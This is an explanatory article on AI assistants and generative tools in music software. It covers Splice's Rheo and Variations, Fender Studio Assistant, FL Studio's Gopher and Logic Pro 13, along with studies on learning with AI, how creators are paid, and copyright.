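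The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints instead of answers. The researchers also gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

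| Help during practice | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary assistant did better while they had it but worse once it was gone. Many had just asked it for the answers. They also didn't realise they had learned less, so a learner's sense of progress is a poor guide. The tutor avoided this harm and greatly improved practice scores, but its students did no better in the exam than those with textbooks.

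A smaller experiment more closely resembles learning a DAW, because its participants were adults learning a new software tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python code library they hadn't used before. Half of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others averaged 67 per cent. The AI group was only about two minutes faster on the tasks, a difference that could have been due to chance.

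People who handed most of the work to the assistant scored below 40 per cent on average, while those who asked for explanations or used it to understand concepts scored 65 per cent or more. Each of these subgroups had only a few people. Participants also chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been more interested in learning.

AI tutoring can also work better than good classroom teaching. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a study of 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in an active class and another at home with an AI tutor that the instructors had carefully designed. Median learning gains were more than twice as large with the tutor, and most students spent less time on it than the class took. But the researchers tested students immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show how much they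 remembered later.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on music production, so applying these results to Rheo and Point Mode requires some guesswork and caution.

Losing the ability to do something unaided is less of a problem for a musician than it was for the students. They had to sit mathematics exams without AI, and the questions had right answers. A musician can use her assistant for as long as she keeps the program, and her listeners don't care who added the reverb. The loss still matters if she changes DAW, works in someone else's studio or needs to repair an edit that Rheo got wrong.

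Motivation also differs, because the students had to be in class, while most beginners in music can stop whenever they like, and many probably do so before finishing a song. An assistant that gets a beginner past a frustrating evening may lead to months of further practice. Experiments that last a few hours can't detect that benefit, or identify a user who makes fifty tracks with Rheo and never learns to hear why one mix is clearer than another.

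The results probably apply better to skills that need practice, such as setting a compressor or writing a bassline, than to chores. Naming twelve tracks teaches a musician almost nothing after the first time, so she loses little by leaving it to Rheo. She loses more by letting Rheo set the reverb, because choosing the amount trains her ear.

A beginner could copy the better scorers in the programming study by asking Rheo to explain an effect before asking it to apply one, or by using Point Mode for the first attempt. A few weeks later, she can check whether this worked by doing without the assistant, as the mathematics students had to. She can open a new project and try to give the snare a reverb that suits the song.

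## How Splice's AI tools find and change sounds, and who is paid

When the musician with the two-minute song needs a guitar part, Splice's AI tools can find a loop that a guitarist has recorded, make an altered version of that loop, or write a new part in MIDI. Her choice affects who gets paid and how much of the result she owns.

### Finding a recording

Two recordings of the same snare differ in almost every number stored in their files, so comparing the files directly reveals little about how alike they sound. Search tools such as Similar Sounds typically use a neural network to turn each recording into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the network so that recordings that sound alike get similar lists. Splice has not published details of how its own networks work.

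A toy version needs only two numbers, one for how bright a sound is and one for how long it rings. Suppose the musician wants something close to a snare she already has:

| Sound | Brightness | Ring | Distance from her snare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her snare | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Snare A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Snare B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Kick drum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.71 |

The distance is the length of a straight line between two points on a graph. For snare A it is √((0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.2 − 0.3)²) ≈ 0.14, so snare A comes first in the results. Snare B is exactly as bright as hers but rings so long that it is almost as far away as the kick drum.

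Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which match a named quality. The software can calculate these embeddings for the whole catalogue in advance. With 500 numbers per sound, comparing her snare with three million other sounds takes about 1.5 billion small calculations, which an ordinary computer can finish in a second or so.

Describe a Sound searches with words instead of audio. This usually requires a second network that turns text into the same kind of list. Developers train both networks on recordings paired with written descriptions, so that a phrase's list is close to the lists for sounds people describe that way. If "short, bright snare" becomes (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.28 from snare A and more than 0.8 from the other two catalogue sounds. Words that people use loosely, such as "warm", give less reliable results.

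Search with Sound and Stacks need a network that scores how well sounds go together, not how similar they are. It could learn this from loops that musicians have combined in songs, with random pairs as counterexamples. Splice wrote in 2023 that it had trained its AI on its own catalogue. The matching takes the whole Stack into account, so a musician who swaps the guitar for a piano may also get different suggestions for the bass.

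Every search method gives her a recording that a person made. MusicRadar's *Give Splice one of your own loops* makes this point about Create mode, where the AI only selects loops that fit. Splice also promises never to train AI on the loops people upload to Search with Sound, or to share them with other users.

### Changing a recording

In the Sounds Plugin, Variations generates five new audio versions of a sample after the user licenses it. Splice's help page describes controls for the scale, how much weight each note gets, and how closely the result follows those weights. In Ableton Live, the user can also adjust the complexity of the harmony and rhythm.

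This goes further than the time-stretching and transposing that any DAW can do, because a generated version can contain different notes. Stretching and transposing don't help when two loops share a key but change chords at different times. Splice claims that Variations can make any sample match a chord progression, in any key or tempo and without audible flaws. But its help page for the plug-in describes no way to set when the chords change, so she would have to listen for notes that might fit the chords but come at the wrong times.

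Splice has not explained how the model works. Many audio generators compress a recording into a list of numbers, add random noise to those numbers, then remove the noise in steps while guiding the result towards the requested key and tempo. The more noise they add, the less the result resembles the original, until it is barely recognisable.

Craft turns a sample into an instrument inside Splice's INSTRUMENT plug-in. A basic sampler changes a recording's pitch by playing it faster or slower, so a two-second sung note played one octave up lasts one second and sounds cartoonish. A better instrument uses separate recordings for different parts of the keyboard, so that none has to be shifted far in pitch. Craft may do something similar, because Splice's *From inspiration to expression* (2025) describes an earlier test tool, Play, that turned a sound into a "multi-sample preset". The same test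 programme included Blend, which combines the textures of different sounds.

A third tool, Magic Fit, adapts a sound to the harmony and rhythm of the user's session, which is what the clashing guitar loop needs. Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators* (2026) gave its release date as summer 2026. Splice does not appear to have announced that the tool is out.

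Stem separation also alters a recording, but the recording can come from anywhere. A network estimates how much of the sound at each moment and frequency belongs to the vocals, the drums and so on, then builds a separate file for each. If the musician had lost her project and kept only the exported stereo file, she could use stem separation to turn down the bass. The kick drum and bass share low frequencies, so some of each would probably leak into the other's file. She could also extract the singing from a famous record, but that wouldn't give her the right to release it.

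### Writing new notes

Splice Create's MIDI generators don't need a source recording from the user. Many MIDI generators work like language models, predicting each note from the ones before it.

A model needs training to generate drum patterns, for example, because most possible patterns sound random. If a bar has sixteen steps, and a kick, a snare and a hi-hat can each play or stay silent on every step, there are 2^48 possible patterns, or about 281 trillion. A model trained on existing music favours the small fraction that people would recognise as a beat, which makes it useful but also somewhat predictable.

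Audio-to-MIDI is a separate tool that writes down notes someone has performed. If a musician hums a bass line, the software measures each pitch and finds the nearest MIDI note number using 69 + 12 × log₂(f/440), where f is the frequency in hertz. An A at 110 hertz is note 45. If she hums it slightly sharp, at 113 hertz, the formula gives 45.47, which the software rounds to 45, still an A. At 114 hertz it gives 45.62, which rounds to 46, an A sharp that she must correct by hand.

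The table compares these tools with the features that Synthtopia lists for the Splice Create beta:

| Tool | What the user gets | Listed for Splice Create? |
|---|---|---|
| Search by tempo, key and harmony | An existing recording | Yes |
| Similar Sounds, Search with Sound, Describe a Sound, Stacks | Existing recordings | Not by name, but Rheo can search from a request |
| Variations | New audio based on a Splice sample | Yes, as "sample variations" |
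| Craft | A playable instrument based on a sample | No |
| Magic Fit | A sound adapted to the project | No |
| Stem separation | The parts of a finished recording | Yes |
| Audio-to-MIDI | Notes from a recording | Yes |
| MIDI generators | New notes | Yes |

Craft may be there without its name, since Splice Create includes instruments from INSTRUMENT.

### What four credits pay for

In the Sounds Plugin, the musician pays one credit for a guitar loop and then generates five Variations of it. She previews all five and downloads three, at one credit each. Splice counts each Variation credit as a payment to the maker of the original loop, so the guitarist earns four payments instead of the one from an ordinary download, but nothing for the two Variations the musician didn't download.

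Four credits cost her about 52 cents on the basic plan, 40 cents on Creator at its regular price, and 32 cents on Creator+, which Splice sells at $39.99 a month for 500 credits.

Splice does not appear to publish a rate, so it is unknown how much of this reaches the guitarist. Splice's *Make it till you make it* says that the maker "gets paid another credit" for a Variation, but a credit is what users spend, and Splice keeps part of its price. MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators* reports that Splice will pay makers "equally" for Variations, which probably means the same rate as for ordinary samples.

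Suppose Splice passed on 30 per cent of a ten-cent credit. The guitarist would get three cents per download and 12 cents from this customer. He would need more than 33,000 downloads a month to earn $1,000 a month. The 30 per cent is invented, and the real figure may differ between makers. Many sounds also reach Splice through sample companies, whose contracts would determine how much the guitarist receives.

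Splice reported that it had paid sample makers $10 million within a few years of starting the service in 2015, and $25 million by the time of a later post, *You've paid $25 million to musicians*. Neither total is enough to calculate a rate per download, because Splice described the number of downloads only as "millions".

According to Splice's *How to use Variations in Ableton 12.4+*, people on the Creator, Creator+ and Ableton plans can download Variations in Ableton without spending credits. The rule that each credit pays the maker cannot cover those downloads, so Splice must calculate the payment for them in some other way.

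The amounts could be very small. Splice's *Does licensing sounds in Studio Pro cost credits?* gives a daily allowance of 100 samples. Someone who used all of it for 30 days would get 3,000 samples for $12.99, or less than half a cent each. Few people can use that many, but Splice would lose money on a heavy user if every download earned three cents.

One common solution is to set aside a fixed share of subscription income as a pool and divide it among makers according to their downloads. If the pool is $1,000 and there are 10,000 downloads, makers get ten cents per download. If Variations add 5,000 downloads but no new income, the rate falls to 6.7 cents. A maker with 100 ordinary downloads would then get $6.67 instead of $10, and would need another 50 downloads from Variations to get back to $10. Splice has not said whether it uses a pool. If it does, Variations might attract enough new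 subscribers to enlarge it.

Payment for Craft is less clear than for Variations. Splice said in 2025 that every use of its new AI tools would trigger a payment to the original maker, but it doesn't accept credits inside INSTRUMENT, where Craft runs. Blend draws on more than one sound, and Splice has not explained how their makers would share the money.

The same uncertainty applies to Splice Create. Synthtopia reports that the program makes variations of samples, but its report doesn't give a price or explain how makers are paid. Splice's principles cover "every tool we ship", so the company has committed to paying makers there too. If Create Pro includes unlimited Variations, the amount makers receive will depend on a formula that outsiders can't see.

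### Is it fair to sample makers?

Splice promises to keep investing in human-made recordings and to pay their makers whenever their work "powers something new". Paying them is at least possible with Variations, because each result starts from one known sample. A song generator trained on millions of recordings has no single source for a given song, so its developer would need another basis for payment.

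Splice also says that it trained Variations on "licensed, royalty-free content" and not on users' projects or personal data, but it doesn't identify the content. If it used its own catalogue, the people who made those sounds may have earned nothing from the training itself, because the payments Splice describes come when someone later makes Variations of a sound.

AI Musicpreneur, a blog about AI tools for musicians, pointed out that Splice's launch materials also don't address whether sample makers explicitly opted in. Their contracts may already have allowed this use of their samples, which would make it legal, but someone who signed in 2016 could hardly have expected a tool like this.

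The training statement dates from April 2026 and covers only Variations. A month later, Splice agreed to use music models from ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, as Music Business Worldwide's *Splice partners with ElevenLabs to power AI music creation tools* (2026) reported. According to RightsTech's *Splice Inks 'Responsible AI' Deal with ElevenLabs* (2026), Srivastava, Splice's chief executive, promised that the original sample makers would be paid each time someone used a product from this deal. That promise leaves open whose music trained the models.

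Splice Create adds two components that this promise doesn't clearly cover. The MIDI generators don't start from a sample, so there is no obvious maker to pay. Splice also sells MIDI patterns, and a musician who can generate a bassline has less reason to buy one. Splice has not said what music the generators were trained on. If it was the MIDI in its own catalogue, the people who wrote those files may have helped build a tool that competes with their work.

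The other component is Rheo's language model. Developers have generally trained such models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, without paying most of the writers. Splice has not named the model it uses, though it may have chosen one with a better record. Splice's claim that its music AI starts "with a creator who gets paid" is therefore strongest for Variations and weakest for Rheo, the assistant that Splice Create is built around.

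Some sample makers support the company. Ms Mavy, who runs the sample label Afroplug, told Music Business Worldwide that paying on download gives makers more ways to earn. The sample maker Oliver praised Splice for building the tools with creators, and Splice says that more than 50 producers and sample makers tested the early versions. The endorsements come from people with something at stake, but they were part of the launch publicity, where a company is unlikely to include complaints. A survey of makers, with their earnings before and after April 2026, would be much better evidence.

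Ms Mavy's argument also holds better for some makers than for others. A customer with four credits might once have bought four loops from four people. If she now buys one loop and three Variations of it, she spends the same amount, but one maker gets all of it. Variations could concentrate income among people whose loops are already popular. They could also spread income more widely, if users start to adapt obscure loops that were previously in the wrong key or tempo.

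Because samples are royalty-free, their makers don't get a share of a hit song under any version of this system. A guitarist earns the same from a download however many people hear the song. This was true long before Splice used AI, and many makers accept it in return for a steady income from thousands of small sales.

### The partnership with Universal

Splice may eventually train AI on famous records as well as samples. On 19 December 2025 it announced an agreement with Universal Music Group, the largest record company. The press release, Pressat's *Universal Music Group and Splice to Collaborate* (2025), describes a "joint exploration" of AI tools and a roadmap for commercial products. The companies also plan to look at AI-powered virtual instruments.

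Srivastava gave more detail at the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026, four months after the announcement. She said Splice and Universal were discussing the right way to train on Universal's catalogue. Those discussions were still exploratory. The companies wanted Universal's artists to help design the tools, and hoped to invent ways for people to engage with music beyond listening.

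The agreement fits a wider change at Universal. In October 2025 it settled a copyright lawsuit against the song generator Udio and announced a joint product, according to MusicRadar's *Splice partners with UMG on the development of AI-powered tools*. The article also quotes a pledge that Splice will use AI to build better tools, not to "generate" a library of samples.

Splice's payment rule would be hard to extend to Universal's records, because a Variation has one source, while a tool trained on a million recordings draws a little on each. Records also involve more people, including performers, songwriters, producers and often several publishers. Permission from the record company may not settle what the artists want or are owed. Neither company appears to have released a product from the partnership, and there is no evidence that Splice Create uses any of Universal's music.

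### What the musician owns

Splice tells customers that they own what they make, meaning that Splice doesn't claim their songs. But a company's terms can't create a copyright where the law recognises none. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so it may cover some parts of a song and not others.

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that people who use AI as a tool keep the copyright in their own contributions. They can also protect a creative arrangement of AI-made material, and their own changes to it if those are creative enough. But the Office found that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give users enough control to count as authors. It also concluded that merely picking a favourite among outputs they didn't control does not make users authors.

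That reasoning fits Variations closely. The musician moves a few controls, hears five results and picks one, which is probably not enough to make her its author. If the guitarist's original playing is still recognisable in the result, that part belongs to him or to whoever bought his rights. The table applies the Office's approach to her song:

| Part of the song | Probable position in US law |
|---|---|
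| The words and melody she wrote, and her recorded singing | Hers |
| A Splice guitar loop | Someone else's, which she may use under a non-exclusive licence |
| A Variation of that loop | The recognisable original is someone else's, and the AI's additions may belong to nobody |
| A generated bassline she left unchanged | Probably nobody's |
| A generated bassline she rewrote | Her changes are hers if they are creative enough |
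| A bassline she hummed and converted to MIDI | Hers |
| The arrangement of the whole song | Hers if she made creative choices |

She can release all of it, since Variations carry the same royalty-free licence as the samples they come from. If someone copies her, she could act against a person who took her vocal melody, but probably not against one who took only the unchanged bassline. When she registers the song, she must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from her claim, along with the samples other people made.

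Later rulings have supported the basic rule without settling the harder cases. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture and disclaimed any human contribution, so the court didn't have to decide how much would be enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

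A lawsuit by the artist Jason Allen deals more directly with that question. He entered at least 624 prompts to make an image with the generator Midjourney, and the Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up his claim to the AI-generated parts. Rheo's users are in a better position than Allen if they ask it for technical help, because a person who sings a melody and asks an assistant to add reverb has still written and performed the melody. Someone who asks for a complete set of parts and accepts the first results has a much weaker claim, perhaps only to the arrangement. Other countries have different rules.

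### Do shared samples make songs sound alike?

A non-exclusive licence has an artistic drawback as well as a legal one. Most of Sabrina Carpenter's hit "Espresso" comes from a sample pack on Splice, according to The Verge's interview *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on where to draw hard lines*. Another song that used the guitar loop from "Espresso" now would remind people of that song.

Most overlap is less obvious. Splice's downloads in 2024 averaged roughly 115 per sound in the catalogue, and popular loops must be far above that. Most downloads never reach a released song, and producers often cut up or disguise the ones that do, so the figure measures how widely people share the sounds but not how similar their finished songs are.

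Matching software could make the problem worse. If thousands of beginners start with similar drum loops and accept the first bass that fits, many will get the same bass. But the producer Zaytoven told MusicRadar that he makes so many beats that they can start to sound alike, and that Create mode led him to ideas he wouldn't normally have had. He was Splice's launch partner for the feature, but his point is plausible, since a search tool can make one person's songs more varied even if it makes different people's songs more alike.

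Splice's main reply to the objection is Variations, which it promotes as a way to "move beyond popular, recognizable sounds". Each user gets their own version of a loop, which should reduce exact duplicates between songs. But the tool is designed to preserve the character of the original, so a hundred Variations of one famous guitar loop may still sound alike. The MIDI generators have a similar limit if they favour the most common patterns in their training data.

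Nobody appears to have tested whether songs made with these tools are more alike than other songs. A fair test would be to give two groups of producers the same brief, let only one group use the matching and Variation tools, and have listeners who don't know which group made each song judge how similar each group's songs are. Musicians who worry about sameness can use the Rare Finds filter, rewrite generated parts, or cut up a loop and reorder the pieces.

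## Fender Studio Pro and FL Studio: assistants that answer and assistants that act

Fender and Image-Line, the Belgian company behind FL Studio, put chat assistants inside their DAWs before Splice did, and reviewers have tried both. Fender's Studio Assistant answers questions but doesn't change the project. Image-Line's assistant, Gopher, also only answered questions when it began in 2025, but since FL Studio 2026 it can change the project too. Nobody has published a hands-on test of Rheo, so these two are a useful guide to which requests such an assistant can handle.

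### Studio Assistant in Fender Studio Pro

Fender announced Studio Pro 8.1 on 9 June 2026, according to Premier Guitar's *Fender Introduces Studio Pro 8.1* (2026). Its Studio Assistant opens as a chat panel at the side of the screen and answers typed questions by searching the program's manual and online support pages. Fender promises "real-time creative and technical guidance".

The reviewer in Sound On Sound's *Fender Studio Pro 8.1* had written tutorials on the program for years, always with its manual at hand, and so was well placed to spot wrong answers. The manual is thorough, but its search function is poor, so a better way to search it would be welcome.

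The reviewer began with "How does this work?" and got a curt reply about the meaning of the word "this". The assistant handled specific questions about Studio Pro much better, giving detailed instructions that the reviewer could keep in a floating window while following them. It also answered general questions about production, such as what compression is for. The reviewer called this part "really rather brilliant".

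The creative guidance was weaker. When the reviewer asked how to improve a mix, the assistant gave general tips on equalisation, compression and reverb. The reviewer found no meaningful connection between the assistant and the open project. Although the selected track was audible, the assistant also kept reporting that its volume was at negative infinity, meaning silent, and advising the reviewer to turn it up.

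Fender does not appear to have explained this error, but the software may have confused decibels with gain, the number by which it multiplies the sound. Volume in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(gain), so a gain of 1, which leaves the sound unchanged, equals 0 decibels. A gain of 0 produces silence, or negative infinity decibels. If one part of the software sent a 0 that meant decibels and another part read it as gain, a track at normal volume would appear silent.

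Whatever the cause, the mistake did little harm, because Studio Assistant can't turn up the track itself.

Studio Assistant is still in beta, and the reviewer said it occasionally produced nonsense. Only subscribers to Fender's Pro+ plan can use it, which the reviewer thought bizarre for something so helpful. Sound On Sound's *Fender Studio Pro 8.1 arrives* lists a permanent licence without the assistant at $199.99. A year of Pro+ costs less, at $179.99, and includes both the assistant and a permanent licence.

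The reviewer also questioned Fender's assumption that Studio Pro users want AI, calling it very much open to debate. The review mentions AI's environmental impact and the creative industries' concern about AI, then sets these issues aside to judge the features. The praise therefore applies to the assistant's usefulness, and the reviewer might still object to AI on other grounds.

Fender is less cautious about AI elsewhere in the program. Studio Assistant can't mute a track, but version 8.1 also includes tools from the AI music company Moises that can generate a backing part, such as bass, to suit the user's recording. Every 8.1 user can generate 120 parts a month at no extra cost.

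Fender released version 8.2 in October. According to Mix's *Fender Studio Pro 8.2 Update Arrives* (2026), it expands the program's mixing capabilities and improves workflow, so some of the reviewer's criticisms may be out of date.

### How Gopher changed

Gopher arrived with FL Studio 2025. Image-Line's *Help Menu*, a page of the FL Studio manual, describes this first version of Gopher as a large language model trained on the manual and the company's knowledge base. It was good at finding the right plug-in or keyboard shortcut, according to We Rave You (2025), but could give inaccurate answers on topics that the manual and knowledge base didn't cover.

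FL Studio 2026 gave Gopher access to the user's project, so it can now change a track's level, adjust a plug-in setting or reorganise the mixer. MusicRadar's *You can now control FL Studio with an agentic AI chatbot* calls FL Studio the first major DAW with built-in "agentic" AI, meaning AI that takes actions as well as producing text. The update is free for existing users.

Image-Line's privacy assurances changed too. In 2025, when some users worried about their unreleased music, the company replied that Gopher did not access, collect or use their music, sounds or project files. That can't be true of an assistant that edits projects. Image-Line now emphasises that Gopher does not train on user data, which is a narrower promise, because a company can process or store a project without training on it. According to RouteNote, a music distributor that also publishes industry news, Image-Line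 says recording sessions remain private. The same distinction matters to musicians who work on confidential material when they read Splice's promises about Rheo.

### What Gopher did in The Verge's test

When the technology site The Verge tried the new version, Gopher carried out three requests. RouteNote and AInauten's *FL Studio 2026 turns its AI chatbot into your assistant engineer* describe the results.

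A **four-on-the-floor kick**, the steady pulse of house and disco, plays on every beat. On a grid that divides the bar into sixteen steps, the phrase specifies exactly one pattern, with kicks on steps 1, 5, 9 and 13.

A request for snares on the backbeat also has only one standard answer. In a bar of four beats, the snares go on beats two and four, or steps 5 and 13.

Gated reverb is a large reverb that stops abruptly instead of fading away, a sound typical of 1980s pop. One way to make it on a snare is to put a reverb on the track, followed by a gate, an effect that silences the sound when it closes. With a decay time of 2.5 seconds, the reverb has faded by only about 7 decibels after 0.3 seconds, so a gate that closes at that point cuts it off while it is still loud. A gate placed before the reverb would shorten the snare itself and let the reverb fade normally.

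The third request is the most impressive, since it can involve two effects, their order and several settings. But the technique is well known, and a language model's training text probably includes many examples of it. The other two requests also use standard names for standard results.

Three successes are too few to estimate how often Gopher makes mistakes. The accounts don't describe how the reverb sounded or whether Gopher needed more than one attempt. A busy project with two snares and several unnamed tracks would be a harder test than a simple beat.

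### Why some tasks are harder to hand over

The Verge also found that Gopher could not draw automation, add notes or chords to melodic tracks, or choose exact presets inside plug-ins. This is partly because Gopher can carry out simple commands with familiar names, while these tasks need musical judgement or access to another company's software. Some of the limits probably also reflect Image-Line's choices about which operations to give Gopher.

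Automation is a stored change in a setting over time, such as a fade-out. Setting a track's level takes one number, while automating it takes a series of points, each with a time and a value, and a curve between neighboring points. FL Studio users can draw these points and shape the curves by hand, as Berklee's *Automation in FL Studio* describes.

Even "fade out over the last eight bars" leaves the assistant to choose a curve. At 120 beats per minute, eight bars last 16 seconds. If the gain falls steadily from 1 to 0, the song is 6 decibels quieter after eight seconds, and most of the fade comes near the end. If the level falls steadily from 0 to −60 decibels, the song is 30 decibels quieter after eight seconds and hard to hear. "More reverb going into the chorus" is harder because the assistant also has to work out where the chorus starts. Unless the user has labelled the sections, the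 project may contain only bar numbers.

An assistant could still choose a common curve and let the user adjust it, just as Gopher had to choose settings for the gated reverb. FL Studio can already create repeating wave-shaped automation when the user turns on a switch. Simple automation therefore seems easy to add, and Image-Line may just not have done so yet.

Melodies involve more judgement than drum patterns. Each step on a drum grid is either on or off, but each note of a melody also needs a pitch and a length that suit the notes around it. A four-bar bassline with one note per beat has sixteen notes. If each can be any of the seven notes in the key, there are 7^16, or about 33 trillion, possible basslines with that rhythm, and few of them have a name that a musician could use to ask for them.

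Adding a chord takes less judgement than adding gated reverb, because the chord's name specifies its notes. "Put a C major chord at the start of bar five" calls for C, E and G. Gopher couldn't add chords either, so Image-Line seems to have left out this whole category of action.

RouteNote presents the limits as a way of leaving creative decisions to the artist. Image-Line may see them that way too, but it doesn't apply the principle throughout FL Studio. The program's Loop Starter feature automatically loads a selection of samples for a chosen genre, according to MusicRadar's *FL Studio 2025 introduces AI assistant that offers music production advice*. The 2026 update gave the feature more sounds and genres.

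Presets are difficult for an assistant because many plug-ins keep them in their own browser, which the DAW may have no simple way to search. Controls are easier because a plug-in normally gives the DAW a list of them, which an assistant can use to turn up a filter or lengthen a reverb. Each company also designs its plug-ins differently. Fender's *Effects Signal Routing*, a page of the Studio Pro manual, warns that the interfaces of other companies' effects "vary drastically" and refers users to the documentation for each one.

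RouteNote gives the example of a Rhodes, a type of electric piano. If a user asks for a Rhodes sound, Gopher opens a suitable instrument, but she has to find the preset herself. Finding the preset may be the slow part for a beginner, because a single instrument can have hundreds.

Gopher can't choose presets even in Image-Line's own instruments, where access to other companies' software isn't the obstacle. FL Studio 2026.2, which Sonicstate's *Whats New in FL Studio 26.2* (2026) covered on 3 December, adds Nebula, a browser that gathers the presets from all of FL Studio's instruments and sorts them by type of sound. If Image-Line let Gopher search Nebula, it could probably find the Rhodes. Sonicstate lists no change to Gopher, but this limit looks like the easiest of the three to remove.

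Studio Assistant's advice about the mix is vague. Good advice depends on how the tracks sound together, which the assistant can't work out from their names and settings alone. A vocal at −6 decibels might be too loud in one song and inaudible in another. Software can measure the audio directly, as Waveform's assistant does. Pressure, a compressor in FL Studio 2026.2, can also automatically set its threshold, the level above which it starts to reduce the volume. An assistant with access to such measurements could give more specific advice, although good engineers might still disagree about the best mix.

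### How Rheo compares

The table compares Gopher's reported abilities with what Synthtopia lists for Splice Create. The evidence is uneven because Gopher's results come mostly from a hands-on test, while Rheo's come from an announcement.

| Task | Gopher in FL Studio 2026 | Rheo in Splice Create |
|---|---|---|
| Make a basic drum pattern | Yes | The program can generate one, but it is unclear whether Rheo can |
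| Add an effect to a track | Yes, including gated reverb | Yes, according to the announcement |
| Organise tracks | Can reorganise the mixer | Can group drum tracks |
| Find a sample | Not reported | Yes, according to the announcement |
| Draw automation | No | Not mentioned |
| Write a melody or chords | No | The program can generate both, but it is unclear whether Rheo can |
| Choose an exact preset | No, it only opens the instrument | Not mentioned |

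Rheo may differ most from Gopher in melodies and chords. Splice Create already has tools that write both as MIDI, so Splice would only have to let Rheo operate them. Rheo could then write a bassline in C major when a musician asks for one, which Gopher can't do.

Splice controls the INSTRUMENT presets built into the program, so it could give Rheo a searchable list of them. But Rheo would run into the same obstacle as Gopher with other companies' VST plug-ins, so a musician with a large plug-in collection can expect less help from it than a beginner who uses only Splice's instruments.

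Samples also avoid the preset problem, because Rheo can find a recorded Rhodes loop by its tags without opening a plug-in. However, the notes in a recorded loop are harder to edit than MIDI notes.

Automation is the hardest to predict. The announcement mentions "repetitive production operations", which could include fades, but gives no example. Anyone with the beta could check by repeating The Verge's requests and then asking Rheo for an eight-bar fade-out, a C major chord and a named INSTRUMENT preset. They could also ask how loud the selected track is, which Studio Assistant got wrong.

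## Logic Pro 13: Apple's assistant in an established program

Logic Pro is Apple's professional DAW, more advanced than its free GarageBand. Apple announced an assistant for the Mac version on 27 October 2026 and released it with Logic Pro 13 on 5 November, two days before Synthtopia reported on Splice Create. Apple describes the assistant as a beta in its press release, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple Creator Studio adds powerful new AI features* (2026), although Logic Pro itself is a finished product that musicians have used for decades.

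Apple's Intelligent Assistant is a chat window. Kirn, who reviewed the release for the music technology site CDM, explains that users can ask it questions instead of looking in the manual. It can also carry out some tasks with tracks, mixing, editing and regions (Logic's name for the blocks of audio or MIDI on the timeline). Apple's examples are starting a song, setting up vocal tracks and refining an existing project, according to *Logic Pro’s November Update Adds an AI Assistant and Smarter Music Tools* (Patrick, 2026).

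The vocal set-up would suit the musician with the two-minute song. To set up a vocal track by hand, she adds an audio track, selects her microphone as the input and switches the track to recording. She then loads an equaliser, a compressor and a reverb, which a beginner may not know she needs. Most pop vocals start from a similar chain of effects, so an assistant can reasonably add one with little input from her. But if she plugs her microphone into an audio interface with two inputs, she may have to tell the assistant which one she is using. The assistant also can't choose the right amount of compression until she has sung something.

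### Which company's model it uses

Reports disagree about the assistant's language model. Kirn writes that it runs on Google's Gemini, like other new AI features from Apple. *Apple Creator Studio erhält AI-Assistenten und MotionVFX-Inhalte* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports a combination of models from Apple and OpenAI, as does Patrick's summary of the announcement. After the release, iTouch.hu's *Új funkció csak előfizetéssel a Logic Pro-ban* (2026) reported that Apple describes the models as its own and third-party ones, without naming the third party.

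The evidence for OpenAI is stronger because two writers took that detail from Apple's announcement. Kirn could also be partly right if Apple built its part of the combination on Gemini.

### Searching for sounds by description

Logic's redesigned Browser has a search separate from the chat window. It puts loops, instruments, effect settings and a Splice library in one place. Musicians can describe the sound they want in ordinary language, or drag in a loop to find others like it, and then narrow the results with tags. Patrick thought the new Browser sounded very similar to the one already in Logic Pro for iPad.

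Kirn found the results of searching by description "hit-or-miss". Ordinary keyword search is still available, so a musician who knows she wants a shaker at 120 beats per minute can type that. A poor result also does little harm, because she hears the sound before she adds it to her song.

The Browser also analyses and automatically tags sounds that the user adds, working on the Mac itself. Tagging could help with the home-recorded hi-hat on the track called "Audio 3", because Logic could identify it from its sound. It's unclear from the announcement coverage whether the assistant can use these tags, but Apple makes both the Browser and the assistant and could connect them.

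Logic Pro 13 adds a Splice library to the Browser. Splice had already put its sounds into DAWs from PreSonus, Avid and Ableton, and Apple announced its own integration less than two weeks before Splice Create became public. Mac users can therefore get Splice sounds inside Apple's own established DAW. Apple's phrase "a Splice library" doesn't make clear whether they get the whole catalogue or a selection, or whether the sounds cost extra.

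### What two reviewers thought

Kirn divides the important changes in Logic Pro 13 into touch control and the assistant. He calls touch control mature, uncontroversial and something Apple has long done well, and says the assistant is none of these.

Kirn was comparing it with the touch features. A musician can use an iPad as a second screen for Logic and move several mixer faders at once with her fingers. If she drags a plug-in's window to the iPad, it resizes to fit, even if another company made the plug-in. Kirn wrote that this feature alone sold him on the update. He expects both beginners and advanced users to find the touch controls effortless, and hopes other DAWs copy them.

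Typing a request to the assistant is useful mainly when the musician doesn't know where a control is, or when the request replaces a long series of steps, as with the vocal set-up. To make the snare slightly quieter, she can pull down a fader while the song plays and stop when it sounds right. If she types "turn the snare down a bit" instead, the assistant has to identify the track and decide how much "a bit" is, and she may then have to type a correction.

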